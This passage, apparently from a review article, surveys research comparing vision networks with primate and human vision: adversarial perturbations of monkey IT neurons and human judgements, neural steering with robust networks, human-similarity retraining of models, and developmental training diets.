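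The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet50, which fits the usual view that primate vision is harder to fool than artificial networks. But the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The difference between these networks and the monkey may be larger than measured, because the attack on the networks used full knowledge of their weights, while the attack on the monkey relied on an approximate model. A better model could only have revealed more sensitivity in the monkey.

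People can hardly see changes this small. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. For changes of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, when chance is 50%. Changes of about size 4 were enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. One site normally responded more strongly to pressure gauges than to dogs, and a small change to a picture of a dog reversed that. At size 10, altered pictures from the least preferred categories produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the favourite categories.

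The result comes from one animal and a few sites. If individual IT neurons are no more stable than the units of an adversarially trained network, training a network to copy recordings of them one by one is unlikely to protect it more than adversarial training does. Dapello and colleagues measured their gains from IT data against an undefended network, so those gains are consistent with this.

### How behaviour can stay stable when neurons do not

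Guo and colleagues called their finding an apparent paradox, since primates seem to see robustly with neurons that are easy to disturb. They suggested that primate vision might be less robust than it looks, or that the brain might correct the neurons' errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that receives their signals.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that the paradox arises only if a few IT neurons determine which object the animal sees. If the information is spread over many neurons, disturbing one doesn't necessarily change the decision. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

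A simple calculation illustrates both halves of that claim. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons, which vary independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$. An attack that shifts one neuron by 3 moves the average by 0.003, about a tenth of its standard deviation, so it has little effect on the decision. An attack that shifts all 1,000 neurons by 0.1 in the same direction moves the average by 0.1, more than three times its standard deviation, and can make the decision wrong.

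Guo and colleagues designed each change to alter the response of a single neural site, so they did not try a coordinated attack on many sites at once. They also did not test whether the monkey could still recognise what was in the altered pictures. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that it could, which is plausible because people can barely detect the changes.

Coarser measurements of brain activity do look stable. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people for *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks and the human brain*. They found that the similarity of activity patterns in early visual areas largely followed how similar the pictures looked, even for pictures altered to fool a network. Alterations designed to fool the brain instead might have had more effect.

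If the brain's robustness depends on how large populations of neurons work together, recordings from a few hundred sites will miss much of it. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore want much larger recordings, and more emphasis on behaviour when researchers compare networks with primates.

### Steering neurons with robust networks

The same method can test how well a network models the brain. If a network accurately models what a neuron responds to, researchers should be able to use it to design pictures that make the neuron respond as predicted.

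Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to impose chosen patterns on groups of about ten IT sites in three monkeys. On one day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the sites and used it to alter new photographs, which the monkeys saw the next day. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the activity of $n$ sites, and let $u$ be the direction in which the researchers wanted to push it. They measured

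$$\text{intended effect} = \Delta \cdot u, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta \cdot u)\,u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where the division by $\sqrt{n-1}$ makes side effects comparable between groups of different sizes.

The intended effect was typically 2.7 standard deviations and was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. About 4 standard deviations cover nearly the whole range of a site's normal responses. One site normally fired 54 to 294 times per second but averaged 514 for the altered pictures, even though the alterations were nearly invisible. In another test, the researchers used altered image sequences to draw the letters "MIT" in the activity of six sites.

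In every experiment, the model predicted more control than it achieved. It also predicted that no single change would work for all pictures, so anyone hoping to steer a viewer's brain in daily life would need to know each picture in advance. Gaziv and colleagues controlled about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons, and they did not measure what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, which would explain how changes that people hardly notice could have such strong effects.

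*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attack resistance itself makes a network better at controlling neural responses by comparing an adversarially trained ResNet50 with an ordinary one. Both predicted the responses of face-selective areas to new photographs about equally well. The researchers used each network to create 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower a recording site's response in regular steps. They then correlated the intended steps with the real responses at five sites in each of two monkeys.

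| Network used to design the pictures | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The ordinary network's pictures seemed to emphasise textures such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained network's emphasised the outlines of faces. A related abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports that an adversarially trained vision transformer also steered neurons reliably, so the advantage is not specific to convolutional networks.

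*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a 2026 conference abstract, summarises a larger study by Prince's team. Networks that failed to control neurons tended to alter fine detail in the pictures, to which the neurons responded weakly. Some of these networks could still predict which pictures designed by other networks would control the neurons. A network can apparently contain both features that matter to a neuron and features that don't, and an attack program will alter the irrelevant ones if that is the easiest way to change the network's prediction.

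These tests detect a similarity that other comparisons miss. Under Qian and colleagues' measure, adversarially trained networks were no more similar to monkeys than ordinary ones. That measure used unaltered photographs, whereas the steering experiments show the effect of changing a picture slightly in a direction the network is sensitive to.

Invisible changes to a picture can disrupt the predictions of models that predict human brain scans. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, found that such changes had much less effect on models built on adversarially trained networks. They argue that these more stable models are probably closer to the brain. However, they did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, and Guo and colleagues found in a monkey that neurons can respond to changes of this size.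 A scan averages over a great many neurons, so it might remain stable even if individual neurons respond.

### Changes that sway people

Neurons' responses can change without altering what someone sees, so researchers have to test people's judgements separately. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten networks a layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then designed changes to the pictures that fooled all ten networks at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted further processing. The people then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

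Any visible change can make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the same changes upside down, which kept their strength but broke their match with the picture. People made more mistakes with the upright changes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a plane that had been altered to look more like a dog to the networks. They chose the label that the attack favoured more often than chance.

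With unlimited time, people generally recognised the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Longer viewing gives signals time to travel backwards through the visual system, and this feedback may protect people from attacks. Or people may have other weaknesses that attacks designed on networks without feedback cannot exploit. Only the first explanation gives engineers a reason to copy the brain's feedback connections.

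An overlapping team later found small effects when people could look for as long as they liked. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture. In one experiment, for example, one version of an omelette picture was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to pick the more cat-like one. When no pixel value could change by more than 2/255, people chose correctly, in the sense of picking the version altered towards the named category, 52% of the time. A network that hadn't been used to design the changes picked that version 85.3% of the time.

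About 390 people took part, so the two-point bias is unlikely to be chance, but it is small and appeared when people were forced to choose between two odd options. When people only had to name a picture, they made few mistakes even at a limit of 16/255.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people and networks interpret adversarial images in similar ways. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess the label a machine gave to such an image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and to which labels people could choose from. When the study controlled for those factors, agreement fell almost to chance. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' omelette experiment, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending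 on which category the researchers asked about.

The effect on people is far larger when the changes come from attack-resistant networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals by up to size 30. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories. About 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had very little effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short exposure does not explain the result.

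To compare people with a network fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested a second network of the same type that they had not used to design the changes. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the network's. People's true advantage over these networks may be smaller, since attacks probably transfer more easily to a similar network than to a person.

The studies used changes of very different sizes:

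| Change to a 224-pixel image | Total size |
|---|---|
| Change that people detected at chance level in Guo and colleagues' test | 1 |
| Every value moved by 4/255, the usual limit on ImageNet | 6.1 |
| Largest change in Gaziv and colleagues' main results | 30 |
| Every value moved by 32/255, the limit in Elsayed and colleagues' main test | 49 |
| Typical difference between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |

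A change of size 30 is easy to see, so people may not have been making a mistake. If an attack program paints cat-like features onto a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, above about size 20, pasting in another object is enough to fool people. But Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in photographs of the target category, with changes up to the same size, did not sway people, so the changes made using the networks were a much more efficient way to alter what people see.

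For safety, whether the same changes to a picture alter both people's and the network's answers may matter more than whose answers are correct. A supervisor who sees that a picture has become ambiguous can take over, but gets no warning from a change that nobody can see.

### Pictures that split robust classifiers

A network that is sensitive to the same small changes in ordinary photographs as people are may still disagree with them about more unusual pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using pictures designed to make two robust networks disagree.

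They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two based on transformers. For each pair of networks they chose two categories, A and B, from a list of eight that included lions, race cars and container ships. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator to make this number as small as possible:

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

Here $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that one network gives to A for picture $x$, and $f_2(B \mid x)$ is the probability that the other gives to B. The sum approaches zero only when the first network is almost certain of A and the second is almost certain of B. The generator had learned from real photographs, so the results contained object-like forms instead of the static that such searches often produce. The researchers kept three pictures for each combination of network pair (six) and ordered category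 pair (56), or 1,008 in total.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures by choosing between the two labels, so every picture received ten judgements. Each network predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority vote of the other people who saw the same picture predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

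The design forces the networks' scores to average 50%, so that average doesn't show that they were guessing. When two networks disagree about a picture, anyone who agrees with one disagrees with the other, so their two agreement rates add up to 100%. The four networks scored 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, which average exactly 50%.

A single network could still have scored much higher if the others had scored lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one network's category preferences, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices. The result with real people therefore shows that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the rest, but not that each agrees with people only by chance in general. The same constraint applies to the pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the networks again scored close to 50%.

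The pictures do expose many confident errors. Whenever most people chose the same label, one of the two networks had confidently preferred the other.

Seventeen other robust networks provide a more informative comparison because the researchers had not used them to design or select the pictures. Their answers could therefore match either network's, and their average agreement with people was not fixed at 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. After subtracting the 50% expected by chance, the networks' agreement with people was a little over half of people's agreement with one another. The networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

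The pictures came from a search for robust networks' mistakes, so these figures do not measure how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs. The 17 outside networks share designs and training data with the four targets, so they may have some of the same weaknesses. Nobody has run a similar search for pictures that two people would see differently.

Among the 17 networks, those that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people noticeably more. A sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the study of 118 networks also found that behavioural similarity to people predicted robustness poorly.

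Reznik and colleagues accept that adversarial training makes networks more brain-like in some respects, and they cite the 2026 study by Prince's team as evidence of better control over neurons. They attribute the disagreement to the training's narrow aim. It requires a network to give the same answer for all images within a small distance of each training photograph, but it doesn't specify where the boundaries between categories should lie farther away. They suggest trying classifiers that also learn what the pictures in each category look like, since these have predicted human judgements better in some earlier tests.

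### How close the best defended networks come to people

Attack benchmarks measure only whether a network keeps its answer after a small change. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table combines Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10 with Reznik and colleagues' figures for Swin-L, which is one of the four classifiers they used and among the strongest on ImageNet. All numbers except the limits are percentages of pictures classified correctly.

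| Benchmark | Limit | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Best undefended network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7 | 62.3 | 91.0 |

The attack lowers accuracy by about 18 percentage points on each benchmark. The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The ten most robust networks are less accurate than the best undefended one by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on ImageNet, although part of that gap comes from differences in design. The leaderboard's entries run only to 2024, but Stalder and colleagues' 2026 network reached a similar level on CIFAR-10.

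No human score exists for these benchmarks, because AutoAttack needs to query its target far more times than a person could answer. The closest evidence is a control experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, in which 50 people told cats from dogs without a time limit. When changes to the pictures were limited to 32/255, eight times the ImageNet limit, people made mistakes on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of pictures with the same changes flipped, so the attack raised their error rate by less than five percentage points. But choosing between two animals is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the attack was made using ordinary networks. Gaziv and colleagues showed that such attacks are poor at fooling people.

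People are therefore probably still well ahead of attack-resistant networks at the benchmarks' limits, but by less than comparisons with undefended networks suggest. The most direct estimate is Gaziv and colleagues' factor of two, which comes from one network design and images of nine kinds of animal.

The leaderboard figures also measure resistance to only one kind of change at one strength. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by their worst results. A developer who cannot predict how someone will alter a picture should not expect a network to keep its leaderboard accuracy.

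## Reshaping a model with human similarity judgements

People's similarity judgements show how different kinds of object relate to one another, and adversarial training doesn't teach a network these relationships. In November 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions published a method that uses these judgements to reorganise existing vision models.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in how vision models judge similarity. The models handle close comparisons fairly well, such as between two dog breeds, but are much less reliable on broad ones, such as between a dog and a fish, which look different but are both animals. One standard model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar.

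The method uses choices that people made on a screen, not brain recordings. It still draws on the study of the brain, because cognitive scientists use such choices to infer how the brain organises objects. Brain activity also separates living from non-living things, as people's choices do. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) provides a more direct link. It compares nine models retrained with the DeepMind method with their original versions. Training on behaviour made the models slightly more brain-like, as the retrained versions predicted activity in IT with an average correlation of 0.404, against 0.352 for the originals.

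### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because the models give more weight to background colour and texture. Picking the starfish implies that the fox and the cat are the most similar pair, so each choice gives information about similarity without anyone naming or rating the objects.

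A model represents each picture as a list of numbers. To get its answer, researchers multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results, which gives the similarity $S_{ij}$ of pictures $i$ and $j$. They then turn the three similarities into probabilities:

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose a giraffe and a turtle have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a car. The model picks the car as the odd one out with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1) = 7.39/9.39 \approx 0.79$, and picks each animal with probability 0.11. Now suppose the turtle and the car are both on a road, and the shared background raises their similarity to 2 as well. The model is then equally likely to pick the car or the giraffe, at 0.47 each. Training on human choices would lower the turtle's similarity to the car.

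### From human choices to a retrained model

The human choices came from a public dataset called THINGS, in which 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, each shown in one picture. These objects can form over a billion sets of three, so the answers cover less than half a percent of the possible sets.

Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model trained directly on these answers quickly overfits to so few pictures and forgets earlier skills. The study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), reports a test of this on two models. Direct training nearly always made them worse than the originals at learning ImageNet categories from one example. It also matched the THINGS choices less well than the indirect method the researchers adopted.

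**The teacher.** They began with SigLIP-So400m, a large model that had learned from pictures and their captions. They froze it and trained only a small adapter, which turns each representation $x$ into $Wx + b$. The targets were estimated probabilities instead of single answers. If people would probably split 60%, 30% and 10% over three pictures, the adapter should reproduce that split and not be certain of the favourite. It minimises

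$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} D\big(p_s \,\|\, q_s\big) + \lambda \,\|W - cI\|_F^2$$

where $p_s$ holds the human probabilities for set $s$, $q_s$ holds the model's, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The second term protects what the model already knows. The matrix $I$ leaves a representation unchanged, and $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. If $W$ equals $cI$, the adapter stretches all distances equally, so every picture keeps the same nearest neighbours. The penalty therefore lets the adapter move broad groups around while discouraging it from scrambling the fine distinctions within them.

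The adapter raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the highest achievable score is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

The teacher then generated similarity judgements in place of people. The researchers ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through it and sorted them into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for which picture was the odd one out. Sets drawn at random worked much worse, probably because three unrelated pictures seldom have a clear odd one out.

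**The students.** Finally, they trained other models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, this time adjusting all the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{match}}(\theta) + \lambda \,\|\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2$$

Here $L_{\text{match}}$ is the mismatch with the teacher, $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $\theta^*$ is their values before this training. The penalty grows as the weights move away from $\theta^*$, which limits how much the student forgets. The variety of photographs also helps, because the student cannot do well by memorising a few thousand pictures.

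### Agreement at broad and fine levels

The researchers collected a new dataset of human choices, called Levels, from 473 participants to test the students. Five people judged each set of three pictures. Some sets contain three different kinds of object, and others contain three pictures from the same category. The table shows the percentage of sets for which each model chose the same picture as most people did.

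| Model | Different kinds, before | After | Same category, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (trained on labelled photographs) | 35.5 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 59.5 |
| DINOv1 (unlabelled photographs) | 52.4 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2 (more unlabelled photographs) | 57.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 62.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B (photographs and captions) | 46.9 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 60.9 |

The largest gains were on broad comparisons, where ViT-L had been close to guessing. Every retrained model scored above 61.9% on these, the rate at which one participant matched the majority of the others. A model can outscore individual people because a majority vote cancels out their quirks. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because they had to match the majority of all five people, while each person had to match the majority of the other four, which is a noisier target.

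Within categories, the retrained models stayed below the human figure of 65.9%, and DINOv1 did not improve. On separate ratings of similarity within categories, the method helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If so, the benefit depends on which objects people judged.

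Copying the teacher might improve a student even if the teacher had learned nothing from people, so the researchers repeated the process without the human-trained adapter as a control. On broad comparisons, a smaller ViT-B model rose from 36.1% to 56.2% in the control and to 67.7% with the full method, so roughly a third of its gain came from the human data. DINOv2 fell from 57.4% to 49.4% in the control, so its whole gain with the full method depended on the human data.

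In another experiment, 49 people rated pairs of pictures on which the fully trained ViT-B and the control version disagreed most. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the fully trained version's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. The raters were told to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, so the result shows that the method captures similarity of meaning, which is only part of how people see likeness.

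### Matching people's uncertainty

A system that hesitates where people hesitate would be easier to supervise. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

In the giraffe example, probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 give an entropy of about 0.67, below the maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The researchers compared entropy with how long people took to answer, since people tend to be slower when unsure.

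On broad comparisons, the original models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's response times, at between −0.01 and 0.18. After retraining, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.51. Response time is a rough guide to doubt, since its correlation with how much people disagreed on these comparisons was only 0.33. The task was also to pick the odd picture out, so the result does not show that a model is well calibrated when naming an object.

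### Few examples and unfamiliar images

The researchers also tested whether the new organisation made the models more useful. For one-shot learning, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled picture per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy at distinguishing pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

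The control models, which copied a teacher without the human-trained adapter, did nearly as well, so most of this gain did not come from human judgements. The human data still helped in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small advantage that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers tested distribution shift with the BREEDS benchmarks, in which a classifier learns a category from some of its subtypes and has to recognise others. It might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles. Retraining improved every model on all four benchmarks. But BREEDS takes its categories from ImageNet, which also supplied the pictures for the generated judgements. A student could therefore have already learned from those judgements that poodles resemble Dalmatians, so BREEDS does not show how it would handle kinds of object missing from the generated set.

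Results on other unusual images were mixed. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average, although the retrained ViT-B still got only 15.2% right. The average gain was 1.8 points on distorted images and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on these tests or lost accuracy. Better models may therefore benefit less, at least from a teacher of this strength.

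### Do models need human judgements?

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) closely matched human similarity judgements without training on any. They took an existing model's representations of ImageNet photographs and found the directions along which those representations varied most. Splitting the photographs at the middle of one direction gives two classes, and each further direction doubles the number, so three directions give eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes.

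Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the THINGS judgements better than the same networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The coarsely trained networks also beat every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more data. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched brain activity poorly, so the classes have to reflect something about the images' content.

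This supports the diagnosis by Muttenthaler and colleagues at DeepMind that models lack broad structure, but suggests an easier remedy. Muttenthaler's team also found that networks trained on Ecoset, a set of 565 categories chosen to reflect human experience, mostly matched people less well than ImageNet networks, and they suspected that Ecoset has too few categories. Mehta and Bonner's finding that far fewer classes could work better conflicts with that explanation. Theirs is a cleaner test because they varied the number of classes while keeping the pictures and training the same. People still influence their method indirectly, because CLIP, which supplied some of the classes, learned from captions that people wrote.

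### When human-like representations help learning

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), published before the DeepMind work, presents a theory predicting that making a model's representations more like people's can make it learn worse. In the theory, a teacher, Alice, describes a new object to a student, Bob. She can answer only questions of the form "is it closer to this object than to that one?", and Bob interprets her answers using his own representations.

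Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a comparison comes out differently for Bob than for Alice. Each answer then works like a binary digit sent down a noisy line that flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. Information theory gives the amount of useful information that gets through per answer:

$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

To place a new object among $n$ known ones in a $d$-dimensional space, Bob needs a number of answers proportional to $d \log n / C(\varepsilon)$. If he and Alice agree on 90% of comparisons, $C$ is 0.53 and he needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 60% he needs about 34 times as many. At 50% he learns nothing from the answers. But at 10% he again needs only 1.9 times as many, because he can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. Learning performance is therefore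 a U-shaped function of agreement, with its minimum at 50%.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most human-like models learned best from a few examples, and the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. The pattern also held on unfamiliar images. The table gives average accuracy in percent for groups of five models, ranked by how well their similarities correlated with people's.

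| Test images | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

Alignment was still linked to few-shot learning after the researchers accounted for accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and it explained about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

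The data support the U shape the theory predicts more than they support its explanation for that shape. The theory predicts that models do worst at 50% agreement with human judgements, but the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average agreement of the 491 models, which may not be 50%. Under the theory, a model would also have to reverse human comparisons systematically to benefit from low agreement, and a model that ignores what people care about would end up near 50%. The good results at low agreement may instead come from particular families of models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all the BEiT models, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, and their training could explain both.

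Moving a model only part of the way towards human similarity might do harm. The DeepMind results don't contradict this, since the method took its least human-like models most of the way to the human ceiling. Researchers could test for such harm directly by stopping the training at several intermediate points.

### From human-like similarity to safe behaviour

Retraining should make some errors easier to anticipate. If a model represents a lizard as similar to other animals, it is more likely to mistake the lizard for a snake than for a fern, which a supervisor can plan for. This is an inference, because the DeepMind tests measured similarity choices and accuracy, not whether models and people misclassify the same pictures. The benefit also applies mainly to broad categories. Retraining improved fine distinctions least, and a car needs those to tell one speed-limit sign from another.

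There is also no good reason to expect the retrained models to resist deliberate attacks, since Hoak and colleagues found that models that behaved more like humans were often less robust. Their tests differ from the odd-one-out task, though, so someone would have to attack the retrained models to find out.

Human-like similarity may help more with assurance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 comparison of six vision models, reports that those that better matched people's broad similarity judgements were also easier for people to interpret. Six models are too few to show that one causes the other. Retraining could also weaken assurance, because it made models with different origins organise images in much the same way. A developer who uses two models to check each other wants their mistakes to be independent, but models trained from the same teacher model may share its mistakes.

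Similarity also depends on what a person is comparing things for, while the DeepMind method gives each picture one fixed position. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, leaving two vehicles. When a picture of a deer provided the context, people picked the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals. Born and colleagues, a team that overlaps with DeepMind's, made similarity depend on a context picture $c$:

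$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

where the matrix $A_c$ strengthens the features that matter in that context. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context, and it helped the DeepMind models as well as ordinary ones.

Another problem is that the judgements a model learns may not represent everyone. The Levels participants were online workers aged 18 to 50 who were fluent in English, and the THINGS choices also came from online workers. The teacher learned a single pattern from all of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people and cultures may differ systematically, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that an average may not represent any actual person and that models may amplify social biases in the data. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) shows that models tuned on each person's own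 judgements reproduced how people's judgements differ from one another, while models tuned on population-level judgements did not.

Even a perfect match with human similarity judgements would leave out what people want. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied this gap with written descriptions of actions instead of pictures. A simulated agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's moral judgements. It used a fixed table of similarities between actions to guess the scores of those it had not tried. Agents with more human-like tables learned faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning.

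In the simplest version of Wynn and colleagues' learning rule, an agent predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the score of a known action by the similarity between the two. If a person scores stealing sweets at −10, where 0 is neutral, and stealing a bicycle has a similarity of 0.8 to it, the agent predicts −8 for stealing the bicycle and avoids it without having to try it first. But if the person had scored stealing sweets at +10, the agent would predict +8 and seek out bicycles to steal. The similarities determine how much the score of one action affects the predictions for others, but the agent has to learn from the feedback which actions to pursue. Wynn and colleagues therefore call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient.

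## Training a network on vision that matures like a child's

Brain recordings and similarity judgements both give a network something extra to match. Researchers can instead keep the usual task, naming the object in a photograph, and change the photographs. Networks normally learn from sharp, full-colour images from the start, whereas a newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and improves over years. If this poor early vision pushes children to recognise things by their overall form, its absence may partly explain why networks see differently from people.

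*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes such early limits as "adaptive initial degradations". Some of the evidence for this comes from children born with cataracts. Even after surgery, they can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an object or face fit together. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these children missed part of the usual slow development. But the children also began life without clear sight of any kind, which might explain the trouble by itself.

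### Cat shape, elephant skin

Suppose a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such pictures with software that repaints one image in the texture of another. They then compared the answers of people and networks. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of all those that follow either cue:

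$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then applied the styles of paintings to all the images in ImageNet, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. It also made the network more robust to almost every distortion they tested, except blur. They attributed the improvement to the network's use of shape.

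Children aged four to six already score about 88%, while Lu and colleagues report that most networks score between 20% and 40%. The image-and-text models they tested also scored below people, but these results were presented in 2025 and predate today's leading models.

A newer study, described in cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures. When Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team filled the outline of a cat or butterfly with small crosses, people could still name the animal, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". The networks also did worse than people on plain silhouettes, whereas most models in Athreya and Malladi's test did better than people. The two studies used different pictures, so neither shows how well networks recognize silhouettes in general.

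### Turning eyesight into a training schedule

Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade training images. Each pass through the training set stands for a fixed number of months of life. They call the result a developmental visual diet.

Poor acuity becomes blur. For an image $w$ pixels wide and an acuity $x$, the width of the blur in pixels is

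$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

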